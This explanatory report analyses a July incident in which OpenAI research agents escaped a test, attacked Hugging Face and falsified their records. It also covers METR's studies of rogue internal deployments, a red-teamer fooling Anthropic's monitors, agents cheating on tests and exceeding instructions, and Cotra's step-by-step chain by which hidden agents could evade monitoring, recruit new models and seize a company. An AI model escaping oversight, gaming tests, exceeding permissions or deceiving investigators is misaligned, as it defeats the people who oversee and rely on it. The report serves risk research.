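The sceptics are probably right that the same model would have been far less dangerous in an ordinary product, but that does not seem enough reason to dismiss the incident. OpenAI has more experience of containing AI agents than almost any other company and had several warnings, yet the agents still got out twice. Developers also have to test new models before they know which safeguards those models need, so they will keep running powerful models in similar conditions. The incident supports the claim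 that such models can escape from a weakly guarded test, though it does not show that they can escape from their developer for good.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a much fuller set, which they think covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board. They discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records.

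Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than the three investigators could read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and its analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They found no sign that it had lied, but admit that they might have missed it. Their figures for the size of the board and the attack are probably sound, since they could check them in several ways, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

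OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 through July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report before publication. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

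A reader of the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised the work but objected to these terms, wanting investigators of AI incidents to have the same kind of access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Similarly, METR wants outside experts to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

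### Other incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. METR began collecting such cases for a risk report covering February and March 2026, so agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions before the July intrusion, though not on the same scale.

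The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR collects known incidents and nobody knows how many others went unreported or how many agents worked without trouble. It also covers only deliberate actions, so a pure malfunction would not appear on it, however much damage it did.

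## Unauthorised AI activity inside the company that built it

The company that built an AI system may be the easiest place for it to run without permission. The company has the model's weights, the chips to run them and the staff to repair the machines, and it pays for all of this. The system only has to avoid notice, which makes this the simplest route to hosted self-sufficiency. In May 2026, METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small operation like this but could not protect it from a determined search. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argues that a better-hidden operation could grow until it controlled the company.

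### Rogue deployments

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research introduced the term *rogue deployment* in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). The term means running a model without the safety measures its developer normally applies, such as a second model that checks the first one's actions. An *external* rogue deployment runs on hardware the developer doesn't control, so the weights have to leave the company first. An *internal* one runs in the developer's own data centre.

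Shlegeris suspects that internal deployments are the bigger problem. A model's weights are so large that a company can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data centre, but this limit doesn't affect a copy that stays inside. That copy also doesn't need an income, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents might not notice the expense of running it.

A rogue deployment also removes most of the chances to catch a dangerous plan. Causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work, so a system that isn't much smarter than people would have to take many suspicious actions, but starting a rogue deployment may take only a few. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the safeguards catch each suspicious action 1% of the time, a plan with 10 such actions has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed, while a plan with 1,000 has less than 1 chance in 20,000. But if the first 10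 actions free the system from the safeguards, they can't catch the other 990.

A hacker or a dishonest employee could also start a rogue deployment on purpose, and a careless employee could start one by skipping a safety step. METR defines the term more narrowly, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. By that definition, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them.

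### What METR found at four AI companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed how AI companies were using their own agents in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could see the models' written reasoning, and the companies could approve which unpublished evidence it disclosed. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

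The METR report found that AI agents acted without authorisation mostly to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one very hard programming task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In another case, researchers told the same model to use a particular AI service, but the account had run out of credit, so the model found a free alternative online and used that. An agent short of computing power could have a similar reason to start a few extra agents on its employer's machines.

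This is good evidence of a motive for a brief, useful theft, but much weaker evidence of a motive to stay for months. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

AI agents have the opportunity to act without authorisation because they often inherit an employee's permissions, which at an AI company can include starting new jobs on its computers. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, but this protects less than it seems to, because employees can start new agents without handling the weights.

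David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks doing the same would be very hard for current models. Rein could plan in private notes, while the models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems. If the monitors had read Rein's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

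Agents could take about as much computing power as the employee they worked for, use it to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. They could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at software projects where progress is easy to check, and much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past the company's monitoring, and the models did little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

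The opening Rein found would have been enough to run about one copy of a leading model. 80,000 Hours reports Rein's estimate that if a misaligned model tried to do anything meaningful, Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. The model might plant some weaknesses for later use before then, but staff would find and reverse most of them.

The July incident suggests that this estimate depends heavily on the company paying attention. OpenAI took 11 days to stop its agents, even though they made little effort to hide from people. METR's assessment is also several months old, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the months that followed.

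### Cotra's chain from a hidden deployment to control

Cotra helped investigate the July incident and published an argument about its implications in August. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the central passages, and Cotra explains the reasoning in more detail in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. The argument has five steps:

1. Agents with a task they can't complete honestly start extra agents that no human knows about, and give them the job of helping the first group cheat.
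2. The hidden agents interfere with the company's security and monitoring. Staff go on supplying chips and power without knowing what runs on them.
3. Whenever the company finishes a new model, the hidden agents try to recruit it, either by sending it instructions or by tampering with its training data.
4. The company hands over more and more of its research and operations to AI, including to the models that have joined the hidden group.
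5. The group ends up in control of the company and of the AI systems it develops. If governments and armed forces depend on those systems by then, the group could seize power over them too.

Cotra's near-term forecast, which concerns the beginning of this chain, is that leading agents will *likely be capable* of setting up a covert and lasting deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Cotra allows that they may be capable of it already, and that a dramatic improvement in company security could prove the forecast wrong. The forecast doesn't mean that agents will set up such a deployment by then, let alone take over a company.

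Cotra also described July's events as feeling "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. Cotra was comparing them with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, usually by a single agent. The figure is an impression of how far agents' behaviour has moved, not a probability of takeover.

### How much of the chain rests on evidence

The first step has the most evidence. METR found that agents could plausibly start a minimal deployment, and the July agents collected credentials and computing resources that they had no immediate use for. Those agents lacked the permissions to launch new agents during the period that outside investigators studied, but Cotra thinks they would probably have done so if one had found an easy way.

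The agents in the July 19 incident may have had those permissions, since they gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that there is still no independent account of that part of the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, thinks the public evidence is compatible with a lasting internal deployment, but doubts that one exists "because we'd see the fires from space by now". That is a poor reason to rule out a deployment meant to stay hidden. It is more reassuring that OpenAI searched its systems afterwards and reported no such deployment.

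Patel also notes that the agents had set up self-restarting programs on Hugging Face's servers, and that Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main groups of machines. The agents thus showed some skill at making software hard to remove. But the programs took their instructions from models running at OpenAI, so they were not an independent deployment.

The idea that AI agents could stay hidden for long is mostly conjecture. Cotra argues that the July agents were easy to notice because they hardly thought about people. If they had expected human investigators rather than an automated grader, they might have put as much effort into fooling people, and Cotra doesn't think this would obviously have been harder than what they achieved.

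METR's earlier findings give a reason to think agents would find it harder to operate while hiding from investigators. Agents do best when they can make many attempts and quickly see whether each one worked. In July they could do this for days because nobody was watching and most failures had no consequences for them. An agent in hiding gets little feedback, and one serious mistake may be enough to get it shut down. OpenAI has restricted access to the model that ran most of the agents, so outside researchers can't test how it would behave if it expected people to check its work.

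A hidden deployment that needs months to succeed must keep its daily risk of discovery low. If that risk is 20%, the deployment has about a 21% chance of lasting a week and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting 30 days. Even with a daily risk of 1%, it has only about a 16% chance of lasting six months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much better at avoiding discovery a deployment would have to be than the agents METR tested. The daily risk might fall if the deployment survived long enough to recruit a new model, which could help to hide it. Cotra expects new models every few weeks.

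A little evidence suggests that newer models might join. The agents of July 19 continued the work of earlier agents, most of which had run on a different model. However, both groups were taking the same kind of test and had the same reason to cheat. A new model with an ordinary job would have no obvious reason to help unfamiliar agents cheat on a test, and it might report them. Nobody has seen agents tamper with a new model's training to make it loyal to them.

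The handover of work to AI is well under way. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told US senators that AI writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo, 2026). He gives about a 50% chance that AI will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. But companies would hand over this work whether or not a hidden deployment existed, so the trend is evidence only that the AIs in one would have more to gain.

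The final step, in which the agents take control of the company, is conjecture, and it is unclear why they would want to. A group of agents that forms to cheat on a test has no use for a company once the test is over. Cotra answers that the group could change over time. It would have its own message boards and no supervision, and versions better at keeping themselves going would last longer. That could happen, but it would probably take a long time, and the company might end the project or replace the machines in the meantime.

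The whole chain also requires misalignment, since a pure malfunction wouldn't recruit new models or hide the electricity bill.

### Many watchers and many steps

A hidden deployment has to evade the software that monitors AI agents, but it also uses chips that somebody has to account for and leaves traces in billing records and network logs that separate teams may check. If anyone becomes suspicious, all these records have to be consistent. A large deployment would be especially hard to explain. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 hidden agents. Adding 100 to Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents would increase the total by only 0.3%, but adding 10,000 would increase it by a third.

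Cotra replies that ordinary mistakes could hide a lot of unauthorised activity. AI agents are often sloppy, so an investigator who found an odd result might blame carelessness. Investigators also rely on AI to read records that are far too long for people, and a hidden group could try to mislead those systems. These problems seem serious for an investigation that begins months later, but they matter less when a billing department finds several hundred chips assigned to no project.

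Each step after the first also needs something else to go wrong. If four more steps were needed and each had a 30% chance, the chance of all four would be about 0.8%. But success at one step could make the next easier, since a group that had recruited a new model would be better at hiding. If the four steps instead had chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%, the chance of all four would be about 8%. Later steps could also become harder, because a growing group takes more actions and has more members that could expose it. Nobody has data on which effect is stronger, so the chain is more useful as a list of things to guard against than as a forecast.

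### Switching everything off

Unlike the victims of an escaped system, the company would know where the computers running it are. Shlegeris writes that a developer could reliably stop an internal deployment by shutting down the whole data centre, "though expensively". The hidden agents would also depend on the company's staff for power and repairs, so they could not keep running if the company were willing to turn everything off.

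A company that caught a model trying to escape could also stop using that model. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this the simplest and most obvious response, and says developers might plausibly adopt it as a policy. Catching one attempt would probably make it easy to catch similar ones.

But the more a company depends on AI, the more it loses by switching it off. Kokotajlo expects people at a fully automated AI company to act like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what is going on. Switching off the AI would stop nearly all the company's research, while its competitors might continue theirs.

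OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that a company will accept some disruption to its work. OpenAI paused its largest training run, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a wider slowdown in the company's development of leading models. But OpenAI had clear proof of a serious attack, knew which model was responsible, and could keep its other models running.

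A vague suspicion would be harder to act on. If a full shutdown cost $1 billion and managers ordered one whenever they saw a 2% chance of a hidden deployment, they would spend an average of $50 billion for each real one they stopped. They would probably order an investigation first. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large deployment from an investigation. If later agents can, the company might never find enough evidence to justify a shutdown and so keep paying for the machines.

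## How long AI hardware would keep running without people

An AI system that took control of an AI company would still need people to generate its electricity, repair its machines and make new chips. If they all stopped working, most of the chips in a large data centre would probably survive for a year, but they would lose power long before that. Robots can't yet replace these workers, so no AI system in 2026 is close to physical self-sufficiency. This is a strong reason to doubt that a malfunctioning system could outlast humanity, though it is much weaker evidence that the system would be harmless.

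In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the specialised chips that run most large AI models. In a hypothetical scenario, technicians stop coming to a data centre of that size, and deliveries of fuel and spare parts stop too. An AI system still controls the software, so it can restart machines and move work between them, but it has no robots.

### What fails first

The power would probably fail first. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* (Bode, King and colleagues) describes eight years of faults in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, which had no backup power supply because of the cost. Power problems in the building shut down the whole machine 15 times, ten of them because of the weather. At that rate, the chance of getting through a year without such a shutdown is about 15%. A full restart could take several hours. The AI system could do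 much of the restart remotely, but it couldn't replace a burnt-out part.

Commercial data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, which could power the site in an outage until the fuel ran out. If power company workers stopped coming too, nobody would repair lines after storms or bring fuel to power stations. The site might then lose power within days, and would very probably lose it within months.

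If the electricity companies carry on as usual, though, cooling becomes the main worry. At Blue Waters, each heat exchanger served four cabinets of computers, which could overheat and switch off if it failed. Seals wore out and leaked refrigerant, and the valves needed a lot of maintenance. Heat exchangers caused only ten interruptions in eight years, but an unattended site would do worse, because staff at Blue Waters caught many other problems in time and eventually replaced all the seals and valve arms.

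The absence of people would prevent some faults. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Natick, a sealed data centre that Microsoft ran under water for two years. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate at similar sites on land. Possible explanations are that the capsule contained nitrogen instead of air and that nobody was inside to bump into equipment or pull out cables. But nobody could repair the broken servers, so the losses would add up over a longer period.

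The network would probably decay slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have a critical error. Over a year, that comes to about 0.7% of the links and 0.6% of the switches.

### How many chips would survive a year

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The GPUs and their memory caused 268 of these interruptions, a rate of about 1,810 a year, or 11 for every 100 GPUs.

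If *N*₀ chips fail permanently at a constant yearly rate *r*, the number still working after *t* years is *N*₀e^(−*rt*). If each of those GPU faults had permanently disabled a chip, *r* would be 0.11, and about 14,700 of the 16,384 chips would still work after a year.

That is too pessimistic, because a restart fixes many faults. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites two figures for the share of failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix, 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If these shares applied to the Llama 3 GPU faults, between 15,000 and 15,900 chips would survive the year. The true number could be higher, since resetting the whole machine fixes some of the remaining faults.

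Other records suggest that few chips fail permanently. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs. The team had tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones. Resets fixed 50 of the incidents, and the other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. At Blue Waters, staff replaced only 123 of more than 4,200 GPUs in eight years.

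The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory fared much worse. By early 2017, after about four years, staff had replaced roughly 8,500 of its 18,688 GPUs, some before they failed, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the Titan data to estimate that 30% of chips fail each year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, is more optimistic because over 95% of the Titan GPUs in the best-cooled position lasted three years. Better cooling could therefore make chips last much longer.

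A newer paper from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, with eight GPUs in each server. Faulty GPU memory is now the most common cause. Even if every fault in a GPU or in the devices connected to it were permanent, the loss would be about 6% a year.

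| Assumption | Yearly loss rate | Chips working after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs need replacing as often as at Blue Waters | 0.4% | 16,300 |
| Llama 3 faults, and restarts cure 73% | 3% | 15,900 |
| Newer Meta record, and every GPU or connected-device fault is permanent | 6% | 15,500 |
| Llama 3 faults, and restarts cure 22.7% | 9% | 15,000 |
| Llama 3 faults, and all are permanent | 11% | 14,700 |
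| *GATE*'s reading of the Titan data | 30% | 12,100 |

These figures assume that power and cooling keep working, that the failure rate stays constant, and that a dead GPU doesn't disable the others in its server. In the Llama 3 record, other server parts such as network cards and power supplies failed often enough to affect about 7% of servers a year. If every such fault and every GPU fault permanently disabled a whole eight-GPU server, only about 6,300 GPUs would remain usable. An AI system could avoid most of that loss by learning to run on damaged servers.

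With only 6,300 chips, the damaged data centre could still run about 50 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters, because each copy needs roughly 125 chips to hold its weights. Training a new model would be harder, because one failure can stop thousands of chips at once. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs.

### Repairs that software can't do

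Automation already handles most interruptions to AI training. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to make significant interventions only three times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that recovered automatically from 89 of 99 failures. But recovery often means moving work to a healthy machine, and fewer healthy machines remain if nobody repairs the broken ones.

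*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) counts maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software faults account for 46% of the tickets, hardware faults for 41%, and problems with the building or its environment for 13%. An AI system might deal with nearly all of the software faults, but many of the other problems require physical work. In *HardwareDx* (2026), a program diagnoses faulty machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each and recommends a repair, which a technician carries out.

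Hardware could fail faster than it did at Meta. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many cases needed repair by the manufacturer. If every such failure were permanent, between 22% and 46% of the hardware would have failed after a year.

Spare parts only help for a while. Manufacturers had stopped making Titan's GPUs before its staff could replace them all. They had also stopped making Blue Waters' cabinets, and the Blue Waters team kept whole racks of other customers' retired equipment on site for parts. An AI system could similarly leave some working servers idle until others failed, which wouldn't need a technician. It might also look for old chips elsewhere, but something would have to collect and install them. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and that data centres retire many GPUs after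 about three years.

### Making new chips

To keep running indefinitely, the AI system would need to replace everything that wears out. Cotra describes part of the supply chain: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto them with lithography machines, and building data centres and power sources. Each step relies on other industries for tools, materials and transport.

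Chip supply is tight even with everyone at work. Cao and colleagues report that buyers waited more than 6 to 12 months for new GPUs during recent shortages, and some couldn't get any. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra said AI companies' demand was already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist on the other side of that debate, argued that factories also depend on unwritten knowledge. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. If they all disappeared and left their textbooks and machines behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that future systems may be able to work out the rest by trial and error. That seems plausible for a system with a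 working factory and time to experiment, but much less plausible for one whose chips are already failing.

The other jobs are scattered around the world. Lee's examples include mining, logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and threading them through crawl spaces. Even if machines did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, the remaining 1% would need a person there. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

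### How far robots have come

Some factories run with very few people. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. But a factory is a predictable place where engineers have designed every task for machines, which isn't true of work such as repairing a flooded substation.

General-purpose robots would suit such jobs better. Cotra said manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though they weren't very useful yet. Lee pointed to their poor hands, short battery life and frequent breakdowns, and imagined a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days' use. If robots break down faster than other robots can repair them, adding more robots doesn't make an AI system self-sufficient.

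Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem in themselves, and that simpler machines working alongside people will stay cheaper for a long time.

If manufacturers made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That might begin to match the human workforce that Cotra has in mind. But today's robots can't do most of the work, and Lee doubts that they will last long enough between repairs. If manufacturers first needed ten years to fix these problems, they would reach 10 million after 20 years.

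### How soon AI could do without people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AI systems is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Lee is sceptical partly because delivery robots and self-driving cars worked well years before they became common. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate faster, because they adopt new technology eagerly and face less regulation than businesses that serve the public.

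*The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that physical production will grow rapidly once AI can direct it. AI would first direct human workers, and robots would later replace them. Forethought expects this growth to begin after AI has sped up its own development, and to be slower at first. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

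Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But that estimate applies only after the last human workers have been replaced, and Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about how long that would take.

Cotra also mentions that very capable AI could do without robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, perhaps based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. This route is hard to rule out, and failure records from data centres provide little evidence about it.

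### Whether dependence would prevent a takeover

An AI system that needs people has a reason not to destroy them. If it killed everyone, its power would fail and nobody would make new chips. A capable system would foresee this and, if it had the goal of surviving, would avoid any plan that ended the human economy. If this argument is right, a lasting AI takeover is impossible until robots can do nearly all the necessary work.

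But a system could do great harm before its hardware failed. A pandemic or an attack on hospitals could kill people within weeks, while most of the chips were still working. The argument also doesn't cover a system that misjudges how long it could last, doesn't care, or has no plan.

AI systems could also depend on people who aren't free, or who don't know what they are supporting. Workers at a power station supply a data centre because they are paid to, and few know which programs run there. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did important physical work, and could manipulate or coerce some of those people into building what the systems needed. Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI model directs every task. Such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, though Lee hopes people would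 refuse to live like that.

Workers' refusal to keep AI running would be powerful while it depends on tens of millions of them, because a system would struggle to threaten or deceive them all. Refusal would also harm the public, since data centres draw electricity from the same grid as homes and hospitals. People could cut off a single site more easily if they knew where the AI system was running. If automation reduced the necessary workforce to a few thousand, or a few hundred, a small group of willing helpers or frightened employees might be enough to keep the system running.

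A system could wait for that to happen without doing anything suspicious, because companies would be building the robots and automated factories for their own profit. But if it ran a 1% risk of discovery each month, it would have only about a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Developers also replace their models often, so the system would have to keep old copies running or pass its goal on to newer models. A fast industrial explosion would shorten the wait, and Forethought warns that it could let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

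Nobody knows how quickly the need for human workers is shrinking. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people it could lose without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time.

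## How much independence deployed agents have in practice

Most AI agents in use today have far less freedom than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They typically write code or answer customers for a minute or two, often while someone waits for the result. This is probably the best practical objection to the argument that malfunctioning AI systems could become self-sufficient, because a malfunction can become a lasting danger only if the agent has opportunities that operators seldom provide. Anthropic's usage data supports the objection for typical agents but is less reassuring about the most independent ones. People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them.

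### Why most faults should end in a small loss

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can look up orders and refund up to $100 per complaint, and each run ends when it closes the complaint. If a fault makes it refund everyone who complains, and the shop gets 500 complaints a day, the shop can lose at most $50,000 daily, and its accountants will notice quickly. The agent has no tool for renting a server, so it can't set up a copy elsewhere. The shop can stop it by cancelling one password, and the model provider can stop it by closing the shop's account.

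These limits cap the shop's losses at the same amount whatever the fault, whether the agent has a wrong goal or has misread a rare word, so they work even if nobody has solved the alignment problem. If nearly all agents work under limits like these, *q*, the share of malfunctions that lead to lasting independence, could be tiny even with millions of agents in use.

The objection holds only if operators set such limits and agents can't get past them. OpenAI's agents got past theirs in July, although they ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products. Usage data can help show how often operators set limits.

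### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a program or sending a message), made mostly by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

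In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent would have to work for far longer than even these turns to run a business or hide inside a company for months.

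About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before they use it.

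Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 12% of its stops, it was asking for a missing password or other access, whereas the July agents searched for passwords themselves. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, but asking makes a small fault less likely to become a large one.

### What the averages leave out

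The threat comes from unusual agents, which averages describe poorly. If 80% of the tool calls had a safeguard, about 200,000 calls in the sample had none that Anthropic could see. Around 8,000 actions looked irreversible. If each of an agent's 100 actions had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be 55%. But such actions probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so most agents would take none and a few would take many.

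Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and independence. Only a few groups scored high on both. The riskiest examples included disguised attempts to steal access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. Another group, agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 for independence but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If they were, some agents already have the kind of financial access that economic self-sufficiency would require.

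The biggest gap is that Anthropic can't reliably link the separate calls a customer's agent makes, so it can't tell how long any of these agents ran. The 45-second median comes only from interactive Claude Code sessions, where a person chose to work with the agent. If a company left an agent running in the background for three weeks, the sample might include a few of its actions but nothing to connect them. Anthropic also excluded groups of actions that only a few customers performed, and the most unusual deployments would be in those groups.

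The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic staff found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. A person was involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, so people supervise least on the tasks where a capable agent has the most opportunity to go wrong.

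People also relax their supervision with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving every action. This kind of supervision seems reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but it works only while someone is watching.

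The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump with each new model. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people were giving them. Turns are therefore short partly because users are cautious, and that caution could fade much faster than a technical limit. Use is also growing, and in later Anthropic data covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, the average user used Claude Code for 20 hours a week. More use creates more chances for a malfunction, even if each agent has no more freedom than before.

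### METR's time horizon

Laboratory tests give a better idea of what agents could do if people let them. METR summarises these tests with a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first time experts on many tasks, which take from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people rather than how long the model works, so a model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes.

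*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. It put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The exact number of hours is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and its researchers had guessed how long some tasks take people. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure was close to the January forecast,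 but the two aren't strictly comparable because METR has since added longer tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task-completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

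In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time mean equal progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take humans 2 minutes gave the models almost as much trouble as tasks that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This makes some early progress look less impressive but barely weakens the recent trend, because difficulty rises much more regularly with human time beyond 30 minutes.

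### From a day's work to months of survival

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can look after itself for 27 hours, let alone for months. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, so the agent fails about half the tasks of that length. The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's horizon at an 80% success rate was only about an hour.

How long an agent could last depends largely on whether it can recover from its failures. Suppose an agent runs into serious failures at a constant rate, so that half of all runs have at least one within 27 hours. This treats METR's horizon as running time, which is crude because the horizon measures difficulty, but it makes the effect of recovery easy to see.

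| Share of failures that end the run | Chance of lasting a week | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of lasting six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 1.3% | about 1 in 100 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 16% | about 1 in 76,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 83% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 89% |

An agent that cannot recover from failures has almost no chance of lasting a month, while one that recovers from 99 in 100 would probably last that long. METR's chart doesn't measure recovery directly. In ordinary work, an agent can often try again after a program crashes, but an agent in hiding may not survive a single serious mistake.

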